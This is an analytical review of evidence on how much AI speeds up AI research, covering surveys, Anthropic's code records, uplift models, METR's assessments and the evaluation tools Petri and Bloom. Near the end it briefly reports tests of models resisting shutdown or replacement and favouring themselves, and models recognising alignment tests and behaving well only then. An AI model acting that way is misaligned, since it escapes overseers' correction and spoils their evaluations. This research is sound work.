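METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff know about the gap between believed and measured speedups, so they may have lowered their answers, either to something nearer the truth or too far. They may also do different work from the other respondents, or have less freedom to move their time towards tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff's answers are nearer the truth, but has little evidence for it beyond the low answers themselves.

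### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic answered a questionnaire about how they use Claude (Anthropic, 2025, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*). On average, they estimated a productivity gain of 50% and said they used Claude in 59% of their work. About one in seven reported a gain of more than 100%. For a year earlier, they recalled an average gain of 20% and using Claude in 28% of their work. The best models available to them at the time of the survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

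In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents chose from bands ranging from getting less done than before to getting over 100% more done in the same time. A 50% gain on this scale means 1.5x as much output. The top band has no upper limit, so the average depends partly on the number used to represent it. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as "done". If someone counted dashboards and small repairs that nobody would have made by hand, their answer is closer to uplift on new tasks than to a gain in value.

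Anthropic also asked about time spent and volume of output for each type of task. For most types, time fell slightly while output rose considerably more, which suggests that people used much of the time saved to produce more of the same kind of work. Some respondents spent far more time on tasks when they used Claude, generally because they had to debug its code or understand code they had not written. Gains were smallest in design and planning, which would limit researchers who spend much of their time choosing what to test more than it limits engineers.

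The survey had obvious biases, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Every respondent worked for the company that sells Claude, and the first question asked for their name. Of the 132 respondents, 68 replied to notices in internal chat channels and 64 replied to direct messages, which went to 207 people on 20 teams. People with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply, and the figures for a year earlier rely on memory.

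Anthropic's later figures come from system cards, which it publishes to describe a new model's capabilities and risks. According to METR, the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 report surveys of fewer than 20 people each. A reader quoted the Opus 4.6 results in the discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The 16 respondents' estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. Without the 700% answer, the other fifteen average about 115%, or 2.15x.

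Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, made them than they would be with no AI. METR describes this as a poll of 130 people on the company's internal chat system. Answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about 4x. A geometric mean multiplies all *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root, so a few very high answers raise it less than they would raise an ordinary average. METR thinks it may suit this kind of data if people's errors are proportional, so that someone is as likely to double the true figure as to halve it. It is not a median, and it can't be compared directly with the ordinary mean for Opus 4.6. The reader who quoted the Opus 4.6 results divided one mean by the other and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better. A like-for-like comparison of the same answers would show at least that difference, because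 an ordinary mean is never lower than a geometric mean. However, the ratio is very uncertain because one of the two groups had only 16 people.

It is also unclear what the respondents meant by 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a straightforward reading, a serial researcher uplift of 4x, in which Anthropic would be as well off without AI if every technical employee could put in four hours of work for each hour they work now. But the respondents may instead have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long by hand, which is an uplift of 4x on new tasks. For a person who spends half the day on work that AI accelerates, this means that AI makes that half seven times as fast. The uplift on old tasks is then 1.75x, and the value uplift is √7, or about 2.6x. Anthropic did not treat the figure as a fourfold speedup of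 its research, and estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2x.

In the same card, Anthropic reports a separate survey of 18 people on whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, because that had happened with the previous model. Respondents said the model was weak at handling vague week-long tasks, checking results and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. These answers are consistent with a large productivity gain, since a tool can save a researcher much of the day and still be unable to do the job alone.

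| Period or model | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to March 2025 | 5 current or former frontier researchers | Progress on algorithms | 1.05x to 2x, middle answer 1.2x |
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic staff | Work done in the same time | Mean 1.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 Anthropic staff | Productivity gain | Mean 2.5x |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed on their tasks | Median 3x |
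| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of their work | Medians 1.4x to 2x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 Anthropic staff | Productivity compared with no AI | Geometric mean about 4x |

### How far to discount self-reports

The early-2025 trial gives the strongest reason for doubt, and Anthropic has seen something similar among its own staff. In the first weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview, several people claimed that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that people had underrated. Even so, METR found a similar pattern among its seven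 highest respondents, with people noticing real help but overstating its value.

Selection probably biases the results in the same direction. People who answer a long questionnaire about AI may have thought about the subject more than most or hold unusual views on it. METR also thinks respondents might give lower figures if they considered the questions longer, as Anthropic's respondents did in conversation.

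Surveys are still useful because they are easy to run inside AI companies, where outsiders cannot run trials, and because they can ask directly about value, which timing tasks cannot measure. METR says that averages as high as those in its survey are not implausible as estimates of the true gain in value.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compare METR's 1.4x to 2x with Anthropic's 4x and conclude that the magnitudes are hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear. The evidence for the trend is good, though less independent than it looks. METR and Anthropic each asked people about two dates in the same survey, and respondents impressed by today's tools may remember last year's as worse than they were. Anthropic's successive polls also differ in their questions and respondents. The surveys from early 2025 don't rely on memory, and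 people reported little dependence on AI at the time. Anthropic's count of merged code per engineer also rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026, although Kwa doubts that all of the extra code adds research value.

The size of the gain matters because forecasts use it as an input. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI can speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. In their model, this requires each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From engineers' reported gains, they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. If engineers overstate their gains, the true figure is further below the threshold.

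For a technical worker in spring 2026, the most useful figures are the median estimates of 1.4x to 2x for value. The lower half of that range is the safer guess because the known errors mostly make people's estimates too high. The 3x and 4x figures probably reflect new tasks.

### Do safety researchers report smaller gains?

None of the averages above is specific to people who work on AI safety. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and others, and they urge companies to find out. They say the easiest ways to start are staff surveys and tests of how well AI systems do research. Trials that compare people with AI systems could also answer the question, but would take much more effort.

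Anthropic's 2025 questionnaire asked for each person's team and whether the role was mainly research or engineering, so it could have compared teams' gains, but the published breakdown by team covers only what people used Claude Code for. Front-end development (building the part of a program that users see) made up 7.5% of the Alignment and Safety team's use, the highest share of any team, and often consisted of charts and other displays of data. On the team that carries out the first large stage of training Claude, 54.6% of use went on building new features, much of it to run extra experiments. These shares of use don't show which team gained more. Extra experiments may well be worth more to a research team than better charts, but a team could also gain a great deal from a category that makes up little of its use.

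METR's own staff are the closest group to safety researchers in its survey, since much of their work is testing what AI systems can do. Their answers may be low because they are better informed about overestimates, in which case other respondents should lower their answers too, and the result isn't specific to safety work. Or their tasks may leave less for AI to do, in which case evaluation researchers gain less than software engineers even when both judge correctly. METR's survey can't separate these explanations, but a survey of several safety organisations that also recorded how each person divides the working day could.

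### Asking better questions

METR mainly advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to define value carefully. It also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more value employees produce. METR expects their answers to be better grounded and less biased because they are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI tools pays off. Managers can compare output across a team more easily than an individual can. But they may have announced a large gain to their own superiors, and at a company that sells AI they have the same reasons as everyone else to give high estimates. Their answers would be most useful alongside those of the people they manage.

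METR would also shorten its survey, since many respondents complained of fatigue, and change the question about giving up AI. Respondents would name the payment they would want for losing their AI tools, and METR would then take the tools away from some of them for a month, which would give people a reason to answer carefully. METR could ask employers for their price as well. It wants to survey the same people repeatedly, so that in March 2027 it could compare the median forecast of 2.5x with the gain they report.

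## What do the laboratories' own records of AI-written code and AI-led work show?

Staff polls depend on what people believe about their own speed. Anthropic also keeps records of what its staff produce, and in 2026 it published some of them, covering the code Claude writes and the share of research work Claude leads. METR has used the company's internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Outsiders can't repeat most of these measurements, and all of them describe the company as a whole.

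### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code was released as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those also count scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its system for attributing code has gaps and because some of the remaining lines were machine-generated rather than written by people.

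The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of speed. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand, and now writes 20 and spends the rest of the day checking and correcting 80 lines from Claude. Claude's share is 80%, but the engineer is no faster. The number of lines each person merges per day is a better measure. At Anthropic, this number was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times as high as in 2024.

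Anthropic attributes this output to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is a mean, calculated by dividing total code by the number of active contributors, meaning anyone who wrote merged code in the previous twelve months. A few very prolific people could therefore raise the figure a lot. It would also rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, though Kwa thinks that unlikely.

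Anthropic says that the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. It also says that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. Many of its staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026, though not everyone agrees. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, which Anthropic says has made human review a bottleneck.

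### From eight times the code to a researcher's output

Kwa's argument starts from the 8x figure and asks what it implies for researcher uplift. His first model is the one used earlier for a researcher who codes for half the day. The value of a person's work is

Y = q_c^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here q_c is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of the day that went to coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI does nothing to speed up the other work. If code output rises by a factor of M, researcher uplift is then

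U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.83x.

Kwa assumed that coding took half of the workday before AI because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary this share. His formula gives an uplift of 4x if coding took two-thirds of the day, exactly 2x if it took a third, and about 1.5x if it took a fifth. Under this formula, uplift exceeds 2x only if Anthropic's researchers spent more than a third of their time coding before AI.

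The simple formula also assumes that people keep dividing their hours in the same way as coding gets faster. Kwa relaxes this with a more general function that economists call CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". It has one extra parameter, σ. When σ is below 1, code and other work are complements, so more code is worth little without more of the rest. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and extra code can partly replace the rest. Researcher uplift is then

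U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where g is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding. Anthropic hasn't published g, but Kwa can work it out from the rise in code output, because the model also implies that M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). For each value of σ, only one value of g produces eight times the code.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of the day spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
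|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less of their time coding once it becomes fast, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become about 23 times as fast. Coding would then take up 17% of the day instead of 50%, leaving about 1.7 times as many hours for everything else. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce eight times as much code, but they do only about a third as much other work as before. The total value of their work is nearly the same in both cases.

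That agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that σ barely affects the answer when M is close to e² (about 7.4), and 8 happens to be close. If code output reached 20 times its old level, the same range of σ would give estimates from 3.4x to 6.0x. Kwa notes that simply extending the trend would put Anthropic above 10x by the end of June 2026. Code counts will therefore become a weaker guide to uplift as they grow.

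The eightfold rise also limits how strongly coding and other work can depend on each other. If they were useful only in fixed proportion, a researcher who had spent half the day on other work could at most double it, so they would have no reason to write more than twice the code. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require coding to be about 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of the day, which Kwa considers implausible. This reasoning assumes that people use their time sensibly and that the new lines are as good as the old ones.

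### Code that matters more and code that matters less

AI probably speeds up writing a quick plotting script more than writing code that a large training run depends on. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes code, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If AI made low-stakes code 27 times as fast to write, it would make high-stakes code three times as fast to write. He also assumes that the two are complements, since more charts can't replace a working training script.

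The result depends on the share of coding time that went to low-stakes work before AI. If it was 90%, eight times the code implies speedups of 9.4x on low-stakes code and 2.1x on high-stakes code, and researcher uplift is 2.33x. If it was 30%, the speedups are 44.9x and 3.6x, and researcher uplift is 2.66x. Kwa rejects shares below 30% because they would require even larger speedups on low-stakes code. He rejects shares above 90% because researchers at a leading laboratory also spend a lot of coding time on work such as code review and large experiments.

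These estimates change by up to 17% depending on how easily one kind of code is assumed to replace the other, and still come out just above 2x. But the cube root is a guess, and Kwa's models leave out any speedup on work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

### Longer code, barely useful code and poor use of time

To allow for AI's longer code, Kwa looked at the ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who finished issues both with and without AI. He estimates that their changes contained 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57, and calls this estimate sketchy. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 gives about 4.4 times as much real code. His model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

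Kwa doubts that wordy code inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Claude already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier. If so, most of the rise since then is real. Even if wordier code explained the entire 2.5x, output would still have risen 3.2x since, which gives 1.8x in the simple formula.

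Readers of Kwa's essay disagreed about how much AI inflates line counts. One guessed that AI writes 25% to 66% more lines for the same function, and perhaps 50% to 100% more once extra tests and instruction files for agents are included. Another proposed having an AI delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does, then comparing how much each sample shrank to measure how much wordier AI code is. Anthropic has the code needed to run this test.

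Some of the new code may also matter little. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. The fixes were useful but, like other work that people do only because AI made it easy, probably worth far less than four years of an engineer's time. Kwa's models already assume that each extra piece of code is worth less than the one before. He thinks uplift would fall below 2x only if AI sped people up more than 20-fold on code that they would never have written by hand and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

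One reader thought that most of the new code contributes little to research. Much of it goes into products such as Claude Code, which may be good for the business without advancing research. An engineer who uses coding agents reported that the main bottleneck had become finding good product ideas. The engineer's team could test more ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

Kwa's method also assumes that researchers spend their time where it does the most good, which leads Kwa to conclude that code and other work can't be strong complements. But researchers may write code because it has become fun, or because merged code is easy for colleagues to see. Kwa expects this problem to grow as uplift grows, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor. One reply pointed out that someone confident that code and other work are strong complements could instead conclude that researchers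 are coding too much. Records of how Anthropic's staff divide their time would help but wouldn't settle the question, because people can choose the wrong mix.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, and he considers 2.5x a reasonable central estimate. He says others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush finds 2x plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. In Rush's example, AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, which leaves roughly 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula then gives about 1.6x. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about who counts as a contributor.

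In the simple formula, uplift is below 2x if useful code has risen less than fourfold. After adjusting for METR's central estimate of wordiness, the rise is only slightly more than fourfold, so even a small further discount for barely useful code would bring uplift below 2x. The code figures therefore fit an uplift of roughly 1.6x to 2.5x, and Rush's example seems at least as likely as Kwa's central estimate. The lower part of that range overlaps with the 1.4x to 2x uplift in value that METR's survey respondents reported.

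### OpenAI's public code

Outsiders can check one of OpenAI's projects because the code of its Codex coding agent is public. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would have needed to write each change by hand. Epoch took the median of the three estimates and added up the hours for each day a contributor worked.

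| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The sharpest rise came in early 2026, when Anthropic's code output per person also jumped from 2.5 to 5.8 times its old level. Because the two companies use different tools and count output differently, seeing a change at about the same time in both makes it less likely that either pattern is a result of how the work was counted. However, three-quarters of contributors' days in the latest quarter still contained less than 12 hours' worth of work, so on most days these engineers merged no more code than someone could have written by hand.

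The estimates are rough. On the median pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, although the models largely agreed on which changes were bigger. Epoch's figures can't show whether people produced more because AI made them faster, they worked longer hours or the project had changed. Like Anthropic's, they cover people building a product, some of whom may do little research.

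### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work.

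Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured in August 2026 (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. Claude did large parts of roughly another two-thirds under close direction (AL3). Together, these two levels made up more than 90% of the work, and none of it had reached AL5.

Anthropic used Claude to rate how much Claude had contributed, based on whatever staff had recorded in internal messages and documents. A constant bias in the ratings would not produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but part of the rise could be spurious if staff began to describe their use of AI more fully or if the mix of recorded work changed.

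Even a perfect index of this kind would not measure speed. Suppose the 26% referred to hours the work would have taken by hand, that Claude's share now took people no time, and that AI did nothing for the rest. The same work would then take 74% as long, a speedup of about 1.35x. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because supervising an agent takes time. Research could also speed up a great deal while people stay involved in all of it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

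*When AI builds itself* also reports a test, repeated with each new model, in which Claude must make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup over the original program in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original program is and don't carry over to real training runs. The test also fixes the goal in advance, which leaves out much of what makes research hard.

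Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments from early 2026 at which one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the person's choice was better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

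### The pace of progress across the company

For months, Anthropic reported these large figures for code alongside a much more modest estimate of how much AI sped up its overall progress. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, it put the effect of AI "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of progress, and said the gains were mainly in engineering, not research judgement. In its August risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company still said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. The uplift for each researcher could be more than 2x even so, because progress also depends on computing power.

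The estimates then rose quickly. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speedup of at least 1.5x, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was the first detailed outside assessment. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers examined internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x),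 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After allowing for other sources of error, METR estimated the true acceleration at about 2x, with a range of 1.3x to 3x.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Taken literally, that would mean a speedup from AI of about 1.7x, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. But METR compared Anthropic's pace since October 2025 with the company's earlier pace, when staff already used Claude to some extent, so the total effect of AI could be larger than the acceleration since then.

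METR also sees reasons its figure could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Much also depends on models the public can't use. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

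Less evidence has been published than the conclusions suggest. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised the company would publish its own analysis.

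METR, which had access to both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's estimate is therefore the better guide to overall pace since October 2025, although readers have to take much of it on trust.

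### What the records say about safety teams

None of these records gives a separate speedup for safety researchers. Anthropic's code counts combine product engineers with researchers, its index covers all of its AI research, and METR measured how fast the company's models are becoming more capable. The code figures may be an especially poor guide to safety work, because they include only code that reaches production, and many throwaway research scripts probably never do.

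Anthropic does separate safety work in its figures for computing power. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research, and about 12% of the part used for research that AI carries out. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

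The two percentages imply that AI-run work makes up about twice as large a share of safety computing as of Anthropic's research computing overall. Safety teams may rely on agents more than their colleagues do. But the difference could also arise because capabilities researchers run very large training experiments themselves, which would lower the AI-run share of their computing. Either way, the percentages do not show how much time safety researchers save.

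Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could safely publish, including how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic's index is a step towards the last. Since the company already sorts its computing power into safety and capabilities work, it could probably sort its code counts and its ratings of AI-led work the same way.

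## What do interpretability and evaluation teams report about their own work?

The laboratories' records mix safety work with their other work. Several people who work mainly on interpretability or evaluations have described what AI does for them, but only METR has tried to measure it from records. One interpretability researcher published an estimate and revised it two months later. Most of the other accounts describe what agents or automated tools did, but not how long the same work took before.

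### Seven people at METR

In February 2026, METR published a research note by Amy Deng, who was testing whether the logs of coding agents could replace randomized trials. She used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven members of METR's technical staff had generated in January 2026, leaving out any that contained confidential information. For each person and day, she calculated a time savings factor from estimates of how long the person spent with AI and how long the work would have taken without it.

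METR calculated the time with AI from the logs. It split each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was directing several agents during it. This is a rough measure of effort, because a single short message counts as ten minutes, while half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing counts as zero.

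METR used two language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarised the agent's side of each transcript but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long those would have taken an experienced engineer who already knew the project. METR instructed it to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that only an agent would have introduced. If a person moved on to a new subject without complaining, GPT-5 counted the earlier request as a success.

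METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. When Anthropic ran a similar check on software project tickets, the correlation was 0.67 for human estimates and at most 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the tasks were different.

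A high correlation shows that the judge can tell long tasks from short ones, but not that it gets the hours right. Nobody did these tasks by hand, so METR was comparing one set of guesses with another. METR thinks the method can distinguish a gain of 1x from one of 10x or 100x, but can't make much finer distinctions.

METR reports factors of about 1.5x to 13x, allowing for day-to-day variation. The table gives the central estimate for each person. The last column gives a rough conversion to uplift on new tasks, assuming an eight-hour day and no gain outside Claude Code.

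| Person | Time savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Active days | Main agents running at once | Uplift over the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 11.3 | 26 | 2.32 | 11.6x |
| B | 6.3x | 4.1 | 19 | 1.52 | 3.7x |
| C | 5.1x | 3.9 | 18 | 1.40 | 3.0x |
| D | 3.9x | 2.0 | 11 | 1.17 | 1.7x |
| E | 3.3x | 3.0 | 20 | 1.19 | 1.9x |
| F | 3.2x | 3.2 | 20 | 1.26 | 1.9x |
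| G | 2.1x | 1.3 | 11 | 1.05 | 1.2x |

The median person had a time savings factor of 3.9x but an uplift of only about 1.9x over the whole day. The gain in value is probably smaller still. Kwa's simplest model, which raises each person's factor to the power of Claude Code's share of their day, gives a median of about 1.6x. This is within the 1.4x to 2x that METR's survey respondents reported a few weeks later. The conversion ignores days when people didn't use Claude Code, and it overstates the gain if an agent ran unattended for some of the recorded hours.

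### Why METR's factors are probably too high

METR treats the time savings factor as a soft upper bound, partly because of task substitution and partly because the judge seems to overestimate times. In most of the 34 samples, its estimate was longer than the person's. It tends to count a task as successful if the person quits the session without objecting. It also reads each transcript separately, so it can't detect when someone undid the work in a later session or started again from scratch, and it may count the same job twice. Some of the overhead of using agents is also hard to remove from the estimates, such as splitting a job into small steps that a person working alone would skip.

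For a few days, METR asked several staff members how many times faster they had completed that day's Claude Code work than they would have without it. Every answer was below the central estimate from the transcripts, and most were below the 90% confidence interval. In METR's early-2025 trial, by contrast, participants' own estimates were higher than the measured speedup.

The question covered the same tasks that the judge had assessed, so low-value extras can't explain the gap. More likely, the judge gives credit for some failed work and assumes a generic engineer rather than a specialist. Respondents may also have answered cautiously, since METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey.

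The bound is "soft" because the transcripts cover only Claude Code. Someone who gained even more from using a chatbot during the rest of the day could have a total uplift higher than their factor, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

### Running several agents at once

Staff member A had both the highest factor and the most agents running at once. He wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, which sometimes let an agent work alone for one to three hours while he started others. He often had more than ten terminal sessions open. Across the group, days with more agents running at once tended to have higher factors, but METR says it can't establish that one caused the other.

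Some of this link comes from the way METR calculated the factor. If two agents each finish an hour's worth of work in the same ten minutes, the estimated time without AI is double what it would be with one agent, while the time with AI stays the same. People may also run more agents on days when their work is easy to delegate. The number of agents can't explain all the differences between people, either. B ran about 1.4 times as many agents at once as G but had a factor three times as high, so the type of task or the person's skill with agents must matter too.

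The most extreme transcript had a factor of 196. A sent two messages asking an agent to compare 23 knowledge-graph tools (software for storing facts as a network) against a written specification. The judge estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand, which implies about four minutes of A's attention. Few people would have spent 13 hours on that comparison. But the factors for A's typical and average transcripts were similar to each other, so a few cases like this don't account for his result.

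Deng's results suggest that trials in which developers complete one issue at a time may understate how much AI can help people who work as A does. METR wants future trials to let participants work on several issues at once.

All seven people work for an organisation that evaluates AI systems, but the study doesn't separate work on evaluations from other programming. The transcripts in the validation sample involved adding features, exploring code, starting new projects, reorganising old ones and fixing bugs. The findings are therefore better evidence about engineering inside an evaluation organisation than about designing good tests or interpreting their results.

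### Tools that build and run evaluations

Evaluation researchers also use AI to automate their tests. A team would normally have to build a simulated workplace, write test cases, run the model and read what it did to find out, for example, whether it deceives its users. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source tool that does much of this. The researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. An "auditor" agent then plays the user, invents the files and software the model can use, and talks to the model over many turns, going back to an earlier point if an approach fails. A second model scores each conversation, on 36 qualities by default, and the researcher reads the most interesting ones.

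Anthropic says that researchers can use Petri to test a hypothesis in minutes, and its shorter announcement specifies minutes of hands-on effort. Neither account gives a time for the same test done by hand. Anthropic says only that building one takes substantial engineering, so the claim can't be turned into a speedup factor. The claim also covers only the effort needed to get a result, and researchers may need much longer to decide whether to believe that result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an early version of Petri when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that people outside Anthropic found the tool useful but doesn't verify how much time it saves.

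Anthropic's own pilot of the tool produced 7,770 conversations by running 111 scenarios on each of 14 models with five different auditor models. Anthropic says transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process). If each were 20,000 tokens long, a person would need about two working weeks to read 1% of the pilot's transcripts in full. Researchers therefore depend on the scoring model, and Anthropic found slight evidence that some scoring models favour models from their own family. It advises users to compare the scores with transcripts they have read themselves before running large-scale tests.

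Anthropic's second tool, Bloom, examines one behaviour in depth. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom writes scenarios meant to provoke it, runs them and estimates how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic says that devising, refining and generating four evaluations took only a few days. It ran them on 16 models. One tested whether a model favours itself when asked to choose between AI systems, and another tested whether it resists being shut down or replaced.

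Anthropic checked the quality of Bloom's results but not the time it saved. It gave Claude models instructions that made them behave oddly in ten different ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the ordinary model. In the tenth case, a manual review found that the ordinary model behaved in much the same way. On 40 hand-scored transcripts, the best of 11 scoring models had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. Anthropic also used Bloom to repeat an earlier evaluation of self-preference and got the same ranking of models, but it doesn't report how many hours either method took, so their speed can't be compared.

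An evaluation that takes little time to build may also be less useful. Anthropic admits that the simulated software Petri creates isn't always realistic. In November 2026, METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the environment looks fake. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, researchers have to spend some of the time they saved making the scenario more convincing.

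Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, so that people in other organisations will see the tool's results as neutral. An independent owner would also be well placed to measure how long evaluations take with and without Petri.

### Checking what the models find

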